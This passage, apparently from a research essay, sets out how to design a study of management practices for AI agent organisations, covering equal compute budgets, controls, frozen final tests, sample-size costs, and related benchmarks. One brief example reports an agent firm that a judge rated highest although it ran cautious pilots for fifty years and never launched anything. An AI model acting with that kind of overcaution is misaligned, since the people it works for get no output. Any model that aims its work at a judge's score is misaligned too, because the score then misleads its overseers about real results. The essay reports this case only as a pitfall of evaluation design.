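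The same simulation shows why a study should include a change in the work. While the error rates stayed fixed, keeping all past evidence raised the value per task from 0.452 to 0.480 for teams that checked both kinds equally, because with more evidence they rarely chose the wrong method. Wang then cut the specialised method's error rate to 8% on both kinds of task from round 25, which made it the best method.

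| Evidence the team keeps | Value per task, all 48 rounds | Value per task, last 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Current round only | 0.583 | 0.712 |
| Last eight rounds | 0.576 | 0.722 |
| Everything | 0.480 | 0.483 |

Teams that kept everything went on counting the specialised method's old errors against it, and most were still using the wrong method at the end. Teams that kept eight rounds adapted more slowly than those that kept only one, but made slightly better choices once the old evidence had expired.

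A study in which nothing changes would therefore favour practices that preserve every lesson. Some of the project series should include a reversal, such as a client who wants the opposite of what it wanted before. Lin and colleagues included reversals on EvoPathBench and compared nine methods with the agent that stored nothing. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the nine adapted significantly better than that agent.

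### Spending the same amount of computing

Meetings and reviews use computing that an organisation could instead use to do the work again. Every organisation in the study should therefore have the same total computing budget, and those without a practice should be able to use the computing that practice would have used for extra attempts, tests or checks.

Comparing self-improvement with simple retries can change the conclusion about whether it helps. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that revised their own harness with agents that simply tried again. The harness here includes the instructions, tools and memory around the model. Each method was allowed five rounds or attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer. The table gives average success rates for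 three models.

| Method | No tests available | Tests available: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the work | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising the harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the first column, making separate attempts beat both kinds of harness revision on average, even though the agent had to choose the best attempt itself. With tests available, revising the harness solved many more tasks than a single attempt. That gain would have looked like strong evidence of learning if the researchers had not also measured the effect of trying again.

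Wang and colleagues then checked whether the revised harness helped on new tasks. They developed it on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested that version on the other 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revision. Each of the three models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 points.

Harness revision did much better on unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, agents have to work out a game's rules and goals by playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it revised its memory, skills and tools, compared with 43.3 with repeated refinement under the same limit of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 with revision and 21.1 with refinement. These games gave detailed feedback and left plenty of room to improve. But the agents improved on the game they were playing, so the result provides little evidence about whether lessons from one project help with another.

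Redesigning a team can also work better than repeated attempts on ordinary programming tasks. *EvoMAS* (2026) reports that teams whose structure had evolved solved 42.7% of SWE-bench Verified problems using 29 million tokens, while choosing the best of several attempts solved 37.8% using 40 million.

The token budget can also affect the result of a comparison. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), two self-improving methods were initially ahead of Kimi Code, an ordinary coding agent, but Kimi Code caught up after about one million tokens. Researchers should therefore compare the organisations at several token budgets.

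### Controls for what the notes contain

An agent may do better after a one-on-one because the manager told it something new, not because the meeting itself helped. In the monthly sales report example, every organisation should therefore have the client's complaint in its project files, whether or not it holds one-on-ones. The study would then measure what the meeting adds beyond that information.

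Outside feedback can have a large effect. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes a test in which late successes fell from 15 of 36 to 5 of 36 when agents no longer received the grader's verdicts. If only the organisations with retrospectives learned their results, the benefit of knowing the results could be mistaken for a benefit of the retrospectives.

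Some other explanations need extra groups alongside the eight combinations:

| Extra group | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Agents read full records of past work but write no reflections | Whether reflection adds anything to the record |
| Agents read equally long lessons from unrelated work | Whether extra text alone changes their behaviour |
| The organisation replaces a random agent whenever a matched organisation removes one after a review | Whether reviews choose the right agent, or any fresh start would help |

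EvoPathBench ran a version of the first comparison. On new tasks similar to those they had practised, agents that could read the raw history of recent tasks beat the agent that stored nothing by 0.540 points, and agents that wrote reflections beat it by 0.169. When the conditions changed more, the agents with reflections still led by 0.162, but those with the raw history fell slightly behind the agent that stored nothing. Reading the raw history also used almost four times as many tokens in total. Reflection may therefore be worth having because it uses fewer tokens and works better when conditions change, even where it helps less on familiar work.

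### A final test with nothing left to learn

At the end of the series, the researchers should freeze each organisation's notes, rules and membership so that it cannot keep learning during the test, then give it projects that no organisation has seen. *EvoDisco* (2026) tests a single agent's memory this way, letting the agent look things up but not write anything down.

Each organisation should also complete part of the test without its notes. Lin and colleagues did this on EvoPathBench. The agents that wrote reflections scored only 0.015 points higher with their notes than without them, so their lead over the agent that stored nothing was probably mostly chance. Agents using SkillBoost, the most successful method, scored 1.238 points higher with their learned skills, which is much better evidence that they had learned something useful.

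The study should also record whether agents open their notes. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B, one of the weaker models tested, loaded the relevant skills only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. A retrospective could produce a good rule and still have no measurable effect because the agents never read it.

The score in the final test should come from an outside check, such as tests that run the finished program, because a judge could reward the wrong thing. In *Frontier Autolab*, one version of the firm received the highest rating even though it ran cautious pilots for fifty years and never launched a product. That version had an internal critic with strict numerical limits for cancelling projects.

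### How many organisations the study needs

Suppose a practice raises the share of successful projects from 50% to 55%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance threshold. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and every project is independent, the number of projects needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

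This gives 1,560, or about 1,600 with a small margin.

But projects from the same organisation are not independent, because they share its notes, rules and members. One bad rule can spoil many of them. If ρ is the correlation between projects in the same organisation and each organisation does m projects, the study needs

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many projects. With 30 projects per organisation and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 2.45. The study then needs about 3,920 projects on each side, or 131 organisations with the practice and 131 without. At OneManCompany's average cost of $6.91 per PRDBench project, the total comes to about $54,000.

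The result depends heavily on two assumptions, as the table shows. All rows use 30 projects per organisation.

| Difference to detect | Correlation | Organisations on each side | Total projects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 54 | 3,240 | $22,000 |
| 5 points | 0.05 | 131 | 7,860 | $54,000 |
| 5 points | 0.20 | 363 | 21,780 | $150,000 |
| 10 points | 0.05 | 33 | 1,980 | $14,000 |

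Nobody has measured the correlation between task results within a run for an AI agent organisation, and it could be high. When Fang and colleagues ran one self-improvement method four times from the same starting version, its gain on held-out questions averaged 7.2 points, with a standard deviation of 4.9. In an extreme case from Yan and colleagues, an agent with a memory system averaged 50% on 50 customer-service tasks over three runs that differed in task order. The standard deviation between runs was 36 points, compared with about 7 if the task results were independent. That would imply a correlation of about 0.5, although three runs give only a very rough estimate. A small pilot study should measure the correlation before the full study.

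Giving each organisation more projects does not help much. With 60 projects each, the study would still need 106 organisations on each side, and the total number of projects would rise from 7,860 to 12,720. With a correlation of 0.05, it would need at least 80 organisations on each side however many projects each one ran.

The factorial design saves money because it uses the same 262 organisations to measure the average effects of one-on-ones, retrospectives and performance reviews. Adding two more would allow eight equal groups of 33, one for each combination of practices. If no practice works, however, three comparisons have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a stricter threshold and about a third more organisations.

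Testing whether one practice changes the effect of another costs much more. To test whether retrospectives help more when there are one-on-ones, researchers must estimate the effect of retrospectives twice, once with one-on-ones and once without. Each estimate uses half the data, so its variance doubles, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting an interaction of five points therefore takes four times as many organisations as detecting an average effect of five points, or about 1,050 organisations at a cost of roughly $217,000. A study of 264 organisations could detect only interactions of about ten points or more.

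The $54,000 pays for 30 projects per organisation. If these are the projects in the final test, a learning series of the same length doubles the cost to about $109,000, before any extra control groups. People would also spend about 218 hours during the learning series if they held a ten-minute one-on-one every three projects in each of 131 organisations. Researchers could use an agent as the manager instead, but they would then be measuring a different practice.

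Using a more detailed score could save money. PRDBench has about 25 checks per project, so the share of checks passed gives more information than a single pass or fail result. Giving all eight combinations the same project series also removes some of the variation caused by easy and hard projects.

### How close existing experiments come

The experiments closest to this design mostly study single agents. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on series of 9 to 32 linked tasks, in which later tasks could depend on files, facts or decisions from earlier ones. It compared three conditions: wiping everything after each task, keeping the files and memory but switching off the learning step, and keeping everything with learning on.

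This separates the value of old files from the value of new lessons, since one can help while the other hurts. The table shows average scores on tasks about facts and rules for two agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Agent | Everything wiped | Files and memory kept | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 66.1 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Prime Agent | 61.7 | 70.8 | 64.1 |

Keeping its files added about nine points to Prime Agent's score, and learning took away nearly seven. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore wrongly suggest that learning helped. Chen and colleagues warn against treating these differences as the effects of learning, because the runs did not all have equal budgets and they could not measure how much repeated runs varied.

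Lin, Wu and colleagues came closer to a factorial design. On three benchmarks, they tried different combinations of a model to do the tasks and a model to write lessons from them. The choice of lesson-writing model changed the average gain by at most 3.1 points. Lessons from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, were about as useful as those from Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of model to do the tasks mattered more. On programming problems, Qwen3-235B gained as much as 19.3 points from the lessons, while Opus 4.6 gained at most 2.6. The effect of a practice may therefore depend on which models the agents use, and a study with one model would not show this.

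Du and colleagues' experiments with Relic come closest to testing whole organisations, because they compared teams with and without rule-making. But each run covered one program, not a long series of projects, and the teams that made rules used more compute.

| Study | Whole teams? | What the researchers varied | Equal computing? | Final test on new work with learning off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
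| Lin and colleagues, EvoPathBench | No | The learning method, and access to notes | No, but they counted tokens | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, EvoLink-Bench | No | Keeping files, and learning | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues, harness updating | No | The models that write and use lessons | Same learning budget, but no group with extra attempts | No |
| Wang and colleagues, harness evolution | No | Learning or trying again | Yes | Yes, on Terminal-Bench |
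| Du and colleagues, Relic | Yes | Rule-making and enforcement | Same number of steps, but not tokens | Yes, with new teams and fixed rules |

Several business simulations run long enough for performance reviews to matter. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), one agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, choosing contracts and managing employees. *CEO-Bench* (2026) includes investments that pay off only much later, and in *FM-Bench* (2026) competing agents manage squads for several years. These benchmarks compare models, not management practices. He and colleagues found that the best predictor of a model's success was how much it used its notepad, but better models may simply take more notes, so this does not show how much the notes contributed.

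Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, simulated an entire IT company for a year, with many agents in a hierarchy. They measured whether the company's plans and records stayed consistent, not whether its work improved. To test the three practices in this simulation, researchers would have to add outside measures of the company's results and repeat the simulated year many times with each combination of practices.
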